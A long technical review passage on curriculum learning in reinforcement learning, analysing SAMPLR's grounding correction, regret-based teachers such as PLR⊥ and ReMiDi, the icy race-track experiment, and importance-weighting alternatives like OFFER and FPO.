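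Training never optimises J exactly. If π is within ε of the maximum, the equation above limits its average loss over any group of histories H to ε/D(H). This is the earlier ε/p bound for rare ice, with the training frequency D(H) in place of the deployment frequency p. If heavy ice appears in one history in 2,000 in deployment and in half of them in training, the bound falls from 2,000ε to 2ε. This tighter bound is the only formal benefit of a biased curriculum. If training maximised J exactly, the bias would have no benefit, because any policy that maximises J has the best possible deployment return as long as D includes the start of the episode.

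### Levels that never appear in training

Jiang and colleagues assume that P_train and P_dep have the same support, meaning they give positive probability to the same levels. Otherwise, the student may do badly on levels it never trained on.

A missing level does harm only if it leads to histories that no other level produces. Suppose the wheels always slip when a car taps its brakes on ice, and every training road is icy. Before the tap, the student still learns the right values, because fictitious transitions draw a dry road 95% of the time. But a tap without a slip never occurs on the training levels, so the student gets no updates on what follows one. In deployment, about 86% of taps cause no slip. Its estimate of a tap's value would also be unreliable, because that estimate depends on the value of a history that training never corrects.

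Since PLR⊥ trains only on the levels in its buffer, whether training covers the histories that matter depends on which levels the teacher keeps.

### A guarantee for each level

An ordinary ε-Bayes optimal policy is one whose average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 is about a stronger property. Let J_θ(π′) be the average of V_dep(π′ | h) over the histories that the trained policy π meets on level θ. Then π is robustly ε-Bayes optimal if, for every level θ that can occur in deployment and every policy π′,

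J_θ(π) ≥ J_θ(π′) − ε

Jiang and colleagues let the histories depend on the policy, but the tapping example shows why they should stay fixed.

Suppose every car can tap its brakes without losing reward, and one car then drives fast whether or not its wheels slip. After a slip, driving fast has a grounded value of 1.1 and driving slowly has a grounded value of 4, so the car loses 2.9. Its average loss on each kind of road depends on how often the wheels slip there.

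| Road | Taps that cause a slip | Average grounded value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | 80% | 2.31 |
| Dry | 10% | 0.29 |
| Deployment mixture | 13.5% | 0.39 |

The car is ε-Bayes optimal for ε = 0.39, but robustly ε-Bayes optimal only for ε = 2.31. Every robustly ε-Bayes optimal policy is also ε-Bayes optimal, because the deployment loss is an average of the losses on individual levels.

Theorem 1 assumes that π is within ε of the maximum of J on D̂, the histories that arise on the levels where π has the highest regret. It concludes that π is robustly ε-Bayes optimal. The proof is a single line, which has to hold for every θ:

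J_θ(π̄) − J_θ(π) ≤ J_D̂(π̄) − J_D̂(π) ≤ ε

The second inequality holds because the assumption that no policy beats π by more than ε on D̂ also covers the grounded policy π̄. The step from this line to the conclusion is also sound, because π̄ achieves the highest grounded value after every history, so no policy π′ can have a higher J_θ than π̄.

That leaves the first inequality, which requires that π lose no more on any level θ than on the teacher's levels. Jiang and colleagues justify it by pointing out that the teacher's levels maximise regret. That argument works only if the teacher's regret is the same quantity as the loss on the left-hand side.

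### A counterexample with the usual regret

Regret normally compares the student with the best policy for a known level. The following argument, which neither paper gives, uses the mazes from *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* to show how this comparison can go wrong.

The student can't tell the two T-shaped mazes apart. In them, it earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. Ordinary mazes look different, and give 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it. Suppose that in deployment each T-maze occurs 5% of the time and ordinary mazes 90%. The student guesses in the T-mazes and has never learned to solve an ordinary one.

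The student's regret is 1.0 in either T-maze and 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so a teacher that maximises regret presents only T-mazes. On those levels, guessing does as well as any other policy that can't see the goal, so the student satisfies the theorem's assumption with ε = 0. But from the start of an ordinary maze, the student does 0.9 worse than the grounded policy. The first inequality therefore fails, because it would require that loss to be at most 0.

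The student and teacher are at equilibrium here, but the student still fails on 90% of deployment levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this regret stagnation. The paper also uses it to object to SAMPLR's assumption of shared support, since a teacher may put all its probability on levels whose regret cannot be reduced.

Grounding can make the stagnation worse. Suppose that nine in ten of the T-mazes in deployment have the goal on the left. A grounded student always goes left, so it has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right. An ordinary student would change its behaviour if the teacher kept presenting right-hand mazes. The grounded student correctly keeps going left, so its regret on those mazes stays at 2 and the teacher keeps choosing them.

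### A version of the theorem that holds

The proof works if the teacher measures regret against the best grounded policy instead:

G(π, θ) = J_θ(π̄) − J_θ(π)

If the teacher chooses only levels with the highest G, no level's G can exceed the average G of the chosen levels, which is the first inequality. In the example, G is 0 for the T-mazes and 0.9 for ordinary mazes, so the teacher would present ordinary mazes. If the average G of the chosen levels is δ below the highest, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

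Jiang and colleagues also claim that SAMPLR inherits PLR⊥'s property of minimising worst-case regret at equilibrium. This claim needs the same reading, because it can't be right with the usual regret. On the single stretch of road without a brake tap, the grounded policy has a regret of 24 on ice, while the minimax regret policy's worst-case regret is 4.8.

The corrected theorem therefore guarantees good decisions, judged by the probabilities in deployment, after the histories that icy roads produce. It does not guarantee a good result on every icy road, because a car that has had no warning may still drive fast onto ice.

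### What SAMPLR's score measures

In the experiments, SAMPLR's teacher used positive value loss, calculated from fictitious transitions, instead of either kind of regret. This is closer to grounded regret in one respect. Both T-mazes get the same average score, as with the two fruits, so the teacher can't single out the one where the student is wrong.

But the score does not fall to zero when G does. Suppose the student correctly values a T-maze at 0. Half its guesses earn 1, which is 1 more than expected, and the other half earn −1, which positive value loss counts as 0. The score therefore averages 0.5, although the student can't improve. An ordinary maze that the student always fails, and expects to fail, scores 0, so the teacher would again prefer the T-mazes.

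Theorem 1 thus doesn't cover SAMPLR as Jiang and colleagues ran it, on either reading. The replay rule reduces the problem somewhat, because in the racing experiments 70% of the replay probability depended on how long ago the teacher had last scored a level and only 30% on the score. However, a level must first have a high enough score to enter a full buffer.

### Setting aside levels that cannot be improved

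*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes an algorithm, ReMiDi, that makes the teacher move on:

1. Train the student and teacher to equilibrium on all levels.
2. Remove the levels that the teacher was choosing, and freeze the student's behaviour after every history that can occur on them.
3. Train to equilibrium again on the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
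4. Repeat until no levels remain.

The worst-case regret on the remaining levels can't rise from one round to the next, because the student can always keep its previous policy. Its regret on the removed levels can't change. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy, but it does better on the levels that the first teacher left out.

Minimising worst-case regret afresh after each history can produce a policy with high worst-case regret in the original problem. The paper shows this with a bet on which of two levels the agent is in. The agent sees a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time, then bets and wins or loses $100. An agent that follows the signal averages $98 on either level, compared with $100 for one that knows the level, so its worst-case regret is $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal arrives, so an agent that minimises worst-case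 regret from that point ignores the signal's accuracy and bets at random, which gives regret of $100 in the original problem. Grounded values avoid this inconsistency because they use the posterior, which accounts for the signal's accuracy. The proof of Remark 1 relies on this consistency when it treats each history separately.

The experiments gave PLR⊥ and ReMiDi exact regret where possible, so poor estimates could not explain the results. In the first experiment, half of all randomly generated levels were T-mazes. PLR⊥ came to train almost exclusively on them and did worse than ReMiDi on a standard set of test mazes. In another version, half the levels blanked out the agent's entire view. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on these and again did worse, though it still solved many of the test mazes.

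The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for choosing that lever and −1 for choosing any other. On the remaining levels the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is never more than 2. ReMiDi and PLR⊥ both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate. On visible levels ReMiDi always chose correctly, but PLR⊥ had hardly trained on them and failed.

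The last experiment used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances to its actions. On others it had to guess the sign of one number, and gained or lost 10,000. The table shows average returns over ten runs for walking without disturbances. "Minimax return" is a teacher that looks for levels with low returns.

| Robot | PLR⊥ | Minimax return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
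| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but the tasks were built to have a lot of irreducible regret. The paper acknowledges that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on all their levels. Another reason is that existing methods only estimate regret, and the paper argues that irreducible regret matters less when the estimates are imperfect.

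ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur on the removed levels. This was easy in the experiments because each level was deterministic. For levels with random events, the paper suggests either treating the random seed as part of the level or learning a belief model.

ReMiDi doesn't use P_dep, so it can't replace grounding. It addresses the coverage that Remark 1 requires, while fictitious transitions supply the correct odds. The two might work together if the teacher removed levels as in ReMiDi and the student learned from fictitious transitions, but neither paper tests this.

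### How well can regret be estimated?

*No Regrets* measured the usefulness of the levels in the teachers' buffers by their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time. In the buffers of PLR and ACCEL, learnability averaged 0.01 to 0.02 and the average success rate was between 84% and 97%. Levels selected directly for learnability averaged 0.22, with a success rate of 59%. Using learnability as the score within PLR and ACCEL improved their results, which supports the paper's claim that the original score was the main weakness.

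However, learnability does not solve the problem of hidden parameters. The next table compares scores for three mazes, assuming that each maze is a single decision and that the student's value estimates are accurate.

| Score | T-maze, student guesses | Ordinary maze, solved half the time | Ordinary maze, never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regret | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Grounded regret | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
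| Positive value loss | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Only grounded regret ranks the T-maze last. The three practical scores rank it first or joint first, and give a score of zero to the maze where the student has the most to learn. So in this example, using imperfect estimates does not avoid the problem of irreducible regret.

Mead and colleagues derive a different estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), from a lower bound on regret. Take one run of the student through a level. If the environment is deterministic, a better policy could repeat the same actions up to any point in that run and then continue as the student normally does. The best policy must therefore be worth at least

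max_n [r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γⁿV(s_n)]

where s_n is the state after n steps. Subtracting V(s_0) gives a lower bound on regret. The bound is high when the student reaches a promising position and then wastes it. Mead and colleagues average similar estimates over the whole run, and set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level, since the level may be impossible.

They tested MNA in mazes where the agent needs a key, and in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to storage locations. The table shows the share of test levels solved, averaged over eight runs.

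| Score | Key mazes, PLR | Key mazes, ACCEL | Sokoban, PLR | Sokoban, ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| MNA | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Domain randomization solved 52% of the key mazes, so PLR with either of the older scores did worse than no curriculum. But the Sokoban results show that MNA has no general advantage. Mead and colleagues suggest that maximum Monte Carlo may work better where a larger share of the solvable random levels is already difficult.

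The lower bound also assumes that the student could get the same lucky outcome again. If a car taps its brakes and the wheels do not slip, its expected return rises from 8.89 to 9.65. Under the bound, this 0.76 difference would count as regret, even though the car has made no mistake.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, split regret into an error in the value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. They argue that positive value loss captures only the first. Their score adds the error of a model that predicts what will happen next, because a student with a poor model of the environment will misjudge the future. TRACED also favours levels that seem to help the student on other levels. After 10,000 updates in maze tasks, its average success rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used 6% more computing time. A drawback for black ice is that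 the prediction error stays high however well the car drives, because nobody can predict exactly where it will hit ice.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give up on estimating regret. They object that regret measures what a perfect student could gain from a level, when the teacher needs to know what the current student will gain. PACE makes a trial update on each new level and scores the level by how far the policy's parameters move. If g is the gradient of the objective and α a small step size, the update changes the parameters by αg and raises the objective by about α‖g‖², which equals the squared size of the change divided by α. On unfamiliar mazes, PACE had an interquartile mean of 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best of the other methods. (The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results.)

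This score could come closer to grounded regret on the T-mazes. A single guess moves the parameters whether it is right or wrong, so one trial run would give a T-maze a positive score. But if the trial update averaged over many fictitious transitions, the effects of right and wrong guesses would cancel and the score would approach zero. The maze that the student never solves would remain a problem. Failures that the student fully expected would not move the parameters, so PACE would also score that maze at zero.

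## Did the correction work in the experiment on icy race tracks?

As Jiang and colleagues had predicted, agents trained with SAMPLR drove as well as those trained with naive grounding when ice was as rare as in deployment, and better when it was much more common. But the experiment tested less of the theory than they intended, partly because PLR⊥ never produced the surplus of ice that the correction was meant to deal with.

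### The tracks and the methods

The agent drives a simulated car around a closed track, which it sees from above. The simulator draws each training track as a smooth curve from 12 random control points, then makes each tile icy with probability q. An icy tile has no friction and looks the same as a dry one. The agent sets the steering, accelerator and brake, and the simulator applies each choice for eight frames. On a track with L tiles, the agent earns 1000/L points for each new tile it reaches. An episode ends early if the car goes too far off the track.

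In deployment, the ice rate q follows the Beta(1, 15) distribution, so most tracks have little or no ice. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with each method in ten runs of 5 million steps, then tested them on 20 Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. In one test q followed the deployment distribution, and in the others it was fixed at values up to 0.8.

Domain randomization drew every track and its ice from the deployment distribution. PLR⊥ and SAMPLR could replay a track with the same ice, while naive grounding had to redraw the ice.

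The tuning gave SAMPLR no obvious advantage. Jiang and colleagues chose the main learning settings that worked best for domain randomization, then used them for every method. But they tuned on three of the 20 test tracks, with an ice rate of 0.2, so those tracks were not a completely independent test for any method.

### A perfect second simulator

The second simulator and the tile counts made SAMPLR's fictitious transitions exact. If Jiang and colleagues had instead trained a network to predict the next state, its errors would have been hard to separate from the effect of the correction. The results therefore show how SAMPLR performs with a perfect model and the correct deployment distribution.

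The second simulator redraws only the ice ahead, so a fictitious step can differ from the real one only if the car reaches a new tile within the eight frames.

In the paper's main text, the agent chooses its action from the real observation, but in the appendix it chooses from the fictitious state. The discrepancy makes no difference here because the real and fictitious states produce the same image. It would matter in a task where redrawing the hidden parameters changed what the agent currently sees.

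### The results

The table shows the average return and its standard error over the ten runs.

| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
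| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the deployment distribution, SAMPLR and naive grounding perform about equally well. Based on their standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for SAMPLR's advantage is about −20 to 16 points, so any loss from training on extra ice was probably small.

At ice rates of 0.4 and above, naive grounding did no better than domain randomization, so a curriculum over track shapes alone did little to prepare the car for heavy ice. SAMPLR's results were also more consistent. At an ice rate of 0.4, the standard deviation between runs, estimated from the standard errors, was about 35 points for SAMPLR and 123 for naive grounding. Some naive grounding runs probably did about as well as a typical SAMPLR run, while others did much worse.

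None of the agents drove well on heavy ice. The time limit in the original, ice-free Formula 1 test averages 1,950 steps per track, so a car that never moved would score about −195. If the icy version kept those limits, SAMPLR's score of 195 at an ice rate of 0.4 means its cars covered between 20% and 39% of the track on average. At an ice rate of 0.6, they covered at most 19%.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

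Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement is statistically significant at p < 0.001 for ice rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and at p < 0.05 for 0.8. They do not name the test they used. The published averages and standard errors are enough for a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups are equally variable. With ten runs per method, it gives these approximate p-values:

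| Ice rate | SAMPLR's lead over naive grounding | p | SAMPLR's lead over domain randomization | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.15 | 61 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 0.02 | 75 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 0.025 | 20 | 0.14 |

The evidence that SAMPLR beats naive grounding on heavy ice is therefore fairly good, but weaker than the reported p-values make it look. Laps driven by the same trained agent are not independent evidence about the training method, because an agent from an unlucky training run may do badly on all of them. A test that treated every track or lap as an independent observation could produce p-values that are much too small.

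### Why PLR⊥ gave its agents too little ice

PLR⊥'s agents met less ice per tile driven than agents trained with domain randomization or naive grounding, while SAMPLR's agents met more.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks bring higher returns because they are easier to drive, and that regret grows with return. The score they used, positive value loss, makes this more likely because it counts only results above the agent's value estimate. Since the agent can't see the ice, that estimate starts as an average over icy and dry conditions. The agent tends to beat this average on dry tracks and fall short of it on icy ones.

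The earlier example of a single stretch of road shows how this can reverse the ranking. When 5% of stretches are icy, driving fast has an expected reward of 8.5.

| Stretch | Earned by driving fast | Positive value loss | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Icy | −20 | 0 | 24 |

A teacher that followed this score would choose the dry stretch, although the car made its only mistake on the icy one. Good luck raises the score even when the car has no room to improve. *No Regrets* and Mead and colleagues reported a similar preference for easy levels in other tasks.

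SAMPLR scored tracks using fictitious transitions, so a dry track did not score higher just for being dry. An icy track could still score highly because the car slid on it, which probably explains why SAMPLR selected more ice than PLR⊥.

PLR⊥ had the lowest average in every test. Under the deployment distribution, it scored 75 points less than naive grounding (Welch test, p ≈ 0.006). This supports the claim that a biased curriculum can do harm, but here the bias was towards too little ice. Jiang and colleagues had allowed for this, predicting that PLR⊥'s agents would be either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

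### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment didn't include an agent trained on too much ice without the correction, so it doesn't show that such an agent would drive too slowly in ordinary weather, or that fictitious transitions would prevent this. A direct test would train two agents on the same amount of ice and use fictitious transitions for only one.

Fictitious transitions also changed both the agent's updates and the teacher's choice of tracks, so some of SAMPLR's lead over PLR⊥ may have come from better scores for choosing tracks. To separate the effects, a researcher could choose tracks with SAMPLR's scores but train the agent on the real transitions.

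It is also unclear how icy SAMPLR's training tracks were. The paper describes PLR⊥ as drawing new tracks from the deployment distribution, which would produce only nine or ten tracks with an ice rate above 0.4 in a whole run, and almost certainly none above 0.6. If so, SAMPLR trained on more ice by replaying the iciest of these tracks, and the test tracks, with an ice rate of 0.8, were much icier than any in training. However, one of the paper's illustrations shows a training track with an ice rate of 0.6, so the generator may have drawn from a wider distribution.

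### An agent that could not remember the ice

A grounded policy would slow down after crossing many icy tiles and speed up after a long dry stretch. The agents in this experiment could not, because they had no memory of earlier images.

A single image does contain some evidence of a skid. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the documentation for the standard version of the simulator, lists dashboard indicators for the car's true speed, four anti-lock brake sensors, steering wheel position and a gyroscope. If the wheel is turned but the gyroscope shows hardly any rotation, the car is probably sliding. But these readings do not show how many of the last hundred tiles were icy. SAMPLR's gains therefore probably came from better control during slides or a driving style that suits more conditions, rather than from working out each track's ice rate.

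Even with memory, the experiment would still differ from the theory, because the posterior used exact tile counts that the agent never received. Suppose a car coasts in a straight line over ten tiles. Its images look almost the same whether those tiles are icy or dry, so the grounded probability of ice on the next tile should stay near 0.06. But if the curriculum makes five of the ten tiles icy on average, the posterior from the tile counts averages 0.23, and the agent's updates reflect this higher value.

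A memory of past images would reduce this error only to the extent that those images revealed the ice. A fully grounded version would need a posterior based on the agent's own observations. SAMPLR nearly tied with naive grounding under the deployment distribution, which suggests that the error did little harm here, though SAMPLR might have scored higher without it.

### Updates and computing time

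Jiang and colleagues gave every method the same number of environment steps, but the agent was updated more often under domain randomization. Each batch contained 2,000 steps, from 16 simulators running in parallel for 125 steps each. Domain randomization used all 2,500 batches for updates. The other three methods used only those from replayed tracks, about half the total, or around 1,250. SAMPLR therefore did better than domain randomization on heavy ice while using about half as much data for updates.

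The comparison looks less favourable to SAMPLR when computing time is included, because each SAMPLR run took 42 hours, while each run of domain randomization or naive grounding took 24. In 42 hours, those two methods could have trained for about 75% more steps, and the experiment did not test whether that would have narrowed the gap. Including tuning, the racing experiments used roughly 11,500 hours of computing.

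### Has anyone repeated it?

There appears to be no published replication of the icy-track experiment as of December 2026, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies SAMPLR to a new task. The evidence for SAMPLR's advantage on heavy ice therefore comes from one paper and one simulator.

A later paper, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), compares curriculum methods for training four-legged robots, including PLR⊥, ACCEL and PAIRED but apparently not SAMPLR. In one set of results, PLR⊥ had lower average scores than both ACCEL and PAIRED on all five measures. Jiang and colleagues say that fictitious transitions could in principle be added to other curriculum methods, so a new experiment could test the correction with one of them.

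## Can importance weights do the same job?

Fictitious transitions require a simulator that can jump to a chosen state in the middle of an episode. Importance weighting, a standard technique from statistics, needs only a record of which level each episode used and how likely that level was under each distribution. It multiplies whatever the episode contributes to learning by

ρ(θ) = P_dep(θ) / P_train(θ)

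Levels that the curriculum over-represents then count for less, and the others count for more. The average weighted return in training equals the deployment return:

Σ_θ P_train(θ) × [P_dep(θ) / P_train(θ)] × U(π, θ) = Σ_θ P_dep(θ) U(π, θ)

Importance weighting works as long as every level that occurs in deployment can also occur in training. With ice on 5% of stretches in deployment and 50% in training, icy episodes have a weight of 0.1 and dry ones a weight of 1.9. The weighted average for driving fast is 0.5 × 0.1 × (−20) + 0.5 × 1.9 × 10 = 8.5, which matches the average in deployment.

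The weights therefore correct the odds, but unless the designer rescales them, they also cancel the extra emphasis the curriculum put on difficult histories.

### The right weight after a given history

After a history h, the hidden parameters in training follow P_train(θ | h), but the agent should judge its options by P_dep(θ | h). The ratio of the two is the weight that corrects the decision. In Bayes' rule, P(h | θ) appears in both posteriors and cancels, which leaves

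P_dep(θ | h) / P_train(θ | h) = ρ(θ) × P_train(h) / P_dep(h)

where P_train(h) and P_dep(h) are the overall frequencies of the history for the same policy. Among the training episodes that reach h, the average episode weight is

Σ_θ P_train(θ | h) ρ(θ) = P_dep(h) / P_train(h)

So the right weight for a decision after h is the history weight, which is the episode weight divided by its average after h. The episode weight contains an extra factor, P_dep(h) / P_train(h), which returns each history to its deployment frequency.

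If every car taps its brakes, the wheels slip on 13.5% of stretches in deployment and 45% in training, so this factor is 0.3 after a slip. The history weights are about 0.33 (0.1/0.3) on ice and about 6.33 (1.9/0.3) on a dry road. The table shows how much the slips in 1,000 training runs count under each kind of weight.

| Weight | Icy runs | Dry runs | Total | Share with ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
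| None | 400 | 50 | 450 | 89% |
| Episode weight | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| History weight | 133 | 317 | 450 | 30% |

Both kinds of weight give the correct probability of ice, but only history weights keep the extra practice after a slip.

The history weight and the episode weight differ most clearly when a history reveals ice with certainty. The history weight is then 1, because no odds remain to be corrected. The episode weight is still 0.1, so 500 such runs count as 50.

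A learner that optimised perfectly would find the best policy with either kind of weight. For an imperfect learner, history weights keep the earlier bound of ε/D(H) on the loss after a group of histories H, where D(H) is their frequency in training. Episode weights bring back the weaker bound of ε/p, where p is their frequency in deployment. More practice on ice still makes the agent's estimates there more accurate, but those estimates have little influence on each update. If a teacher drew each race track's ice rate q uniformly, the episode weight would be 15(1 − q)¹⁴. A track with an ice rate of 0.4 would have a weight of 0.012, so about 85 such tracks would count as much as one average track.

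### What the designer has to know

Computing history weights requires the average episode weight after each history. A designer could calculate this average from the two posteriors, or train a network to predict an episode's weight from the history so far. An error in the average multiplies all the weights after a history by the same factor, so it changes how much that history counts but not the odds of ice.

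The curriculum keeps changing P_train, so each weight has to be computed from P_train as it was when the teacher chose the level. A network trained to predict the weights has to be updated as P_train changes.

With PLR⊥, even the episode weight is hard to calculate because the replay distribution gives every level outside the buffer zero probability. The designer would have to estimate how often each ice rate occurs among replayed tracks and weight by that. SAMPLR avoids this because fictitious transitions depend only on P_dep and the history.

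### How much noise the weights add

A common measure of the noise is the effective sample size, which as a share of the episodes is 1 divided by the average squared weight. Here it is

1 / (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 1.9²) ≈ 0.55

For a quantity that has nothing to do with ice, 1,000 weighted episodes are therefore about as informative as 550 from deployment. Weighting also raises the standard deviation of a single run's return from driving fast, from 6.5 with deployment sampling to 10.5 with weighted training runs. But weighting helps when rare outcomes dominate the average. If an icy stretch lost 2,000 instead of 20, the standard deviation would be 438 with deployment sampling and 110 with weighting, making each weighted run as informative as 16 from deployment.

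Weights can't replace experience that the curriculum has made scarce. Here, the scarce cases are slips on dry roads, which occur in 50 of every 1,000 training runs, compared with 95 of every 1,000 in deployment. The next table gives the approximate standard error of the estimated value of driving fast after a slip, based on 1,000 runs.

| Source of data | Slips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment runs | 135 | 1.18 |
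| Training runs with history weights | 450 | 0.94 |
| Training runs with fictitious transitions | 450 | 0.65 |

Fictitious transitions do better because they draw a new road surface, with the correct odds, at every slip.

The noise also grows quickly with the number of hidden parameters. If an episode contains ten independent stretches, each with the same bias towards ice, its weight is the product of ten ratios. The effective sample size is then 0.55¹⁰ times the number of episodes, so 1,000 episodes are equivalent to fewer than three. History weights vary less as the car's observations reveal which stretches had ice, because the ratios for those stretches cancel.

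*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) describes how this noise affects training in language models that receive hints so that they produce correct answers more often. The hints bias the model's own answers rather than the environment, but the weights work the same way. A good outcome that is rare in training is missing from most batches, and when it appears, its large weight can dominate the update. For example, if 99% of training roads were icy, 82% of batches of 20 runs would contain no dry road. A single dry run would have a weight of 95 and contribute five times as much to its batch as dry roads should on average.

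Kim and Barke propose a correction based on sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples partly finished answers. Under their assumptions, the correction's variance grows additively with the length of the answer, while that of ordinary importance weights grows exponentially. When they trained a small model on mathematics problems it rarely solved, hints helped prevent a collapse onto a few familiar successes, with or without the correction, and they do not conclude that correction is always better.

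Designers can also accept some bias in return for less noise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. For the icy road, η = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 55% to 72%, but the agent then learns as if the probability of ice were 19% instead of 5%. Driving fast appears to be worth 4.4, barely more than the 4 from driving slowly. With η below about 0.47, the agent would go back to driving slowly.

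### Learning which rare events to simulate

Before Jiang and colleagues described curriculum-induced covariate shift, researchers used weights over environment parameters to account for significant rare events, such as a wind that seldom blows but can crash a helicopter. Ciosek and Whiteson's *OFFER* (2017) trains a policy on episodes from an adjustable distribution and weights each episode's policy gradient, the direction of change that raises expected return. After each policy update, it adjusts the distribution to reduce the variance of the weighted gradient. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under conditions that include a non-zero probability for every possible event. A poor choice of distribution slows learning but doesn't prevent convergence.

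Their main test was a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a car must get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, they shifted the landscape, which changed when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and made the penalties 1,000 times as large. They averaged the results over 48 runs.

When the car could see which kind of episode it was in, OFFER learned to simulate the rare kind about 80% of the time. Ordinary policy gradient learned to handle normal episodes faster than OFFER, but made almost no progress on the overall average, which the rare episodes dominated. When the car could not tell which kind it was in, it needed a single compromise policy, and OFFER raised the rare event's frequency to about 90%. OFFER again did much better overall, and it soon caught up on normal episodes because the two kinds were similar enough for practice on one to help with the other. OFFER also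 trained a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close, a task on which ordinary policy gradient failed.

These frequencies are close to what theory predicts. Gradient variance is lowest when each setting's frequency is proportional to its deployment probability times the size of its gradient. If gradients are 1,000 times as large in the rare episodes, those episodes should make up 0.01 × 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or about 91%, of training episodes. In practice, the designer can't calculate this in advance because the best sampling distribution depends on the solution that the optimiser has yet to find, as *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) points out for a broader class of problems.

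OFFER weights episodes so that it optimizes the average return in deployment. Jiang and colleagues distinguish SAMPLR from OFFER because they also want the agent to be robust across all settings. The car in Ciosek and Whiteson's OFFER experiments had no memory of the episode, so the experiments did not test how an agent should revise its odds as evidence comes in.

### Choosing the training distribution by its results

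Low variance is not the same as fast learning. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy updates uncorrected and use P_dep only to judge the result. Each iteration of their method, FPO, has four steps:

1. Choose a training distribution for the hidden parameter.
2. Update the policy on episodes from that distribution, without weights.
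3. Test the new policy on separate episodes and average its returns under P_dep, using a sum if the parameter takes a few values and numerical integration if it is continuous.
4. Record the result and use it to choose the next distribution.

The first step uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and picks the most promising option, allowing for uncertainty. The model must account for the current policy, but the policy is a neural network with too many parameters to use as input. Paul and colleagues therefore summarise the policy by a "fingerprint", a simple description of the states it visits or the actions it takes.

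They give two reasons for not using weights. The first is that a distribution that speeds up learning may produce very noisy weights, which is a fair objection. The second is that the weights depend on the simulator's unknown transition probabilities. But in their formal setting, the environment draws the parameter once, at the start of the episode. If the simulator records it, the transition probabilities cancel and the weight is ρ(θ).

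They ran three tests, with ten random starts for each method:

- In the first, an agent earns more the closer it walks to a cliff whose position varies, and loses 5,000 if it falls.
- In the second, a simulated half-cheetah should normally run at speed 2, but in 2% of cases the target is 4 and carries a large bonus.
- In the third, a four-legged "ant" has a 5% chance of costly damage if it goes faster than 2.

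The table gives the median expected return of the final policies. For FPO, it shows the version with state fingerprints and an upper-confidence-bound rule for choosing distributions.

| Training method | Cliff | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| Random training distribution, no weights | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Separate gradient for each setting, weighted by P_dep | – | 2,796 | 273 |
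| Sampling from P_dep | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |

The method in the third row is the most relevant to importance weighting. It gives each setting its exact deployment weight and removes the noise from drawing settings at random, yet its return was only about half of FPO's on the half-cheetah and less than half on the ant. Correct weights on the updates therefore did not make up for the lost emphasis on rare events. OFFER hardly improved on ordinary sampling for the half-cheetah, possibly because a policy that never reaches the higher speed gets little signal from the bonus, so reducing gradient variance does not lead to simulating the rare event more often.

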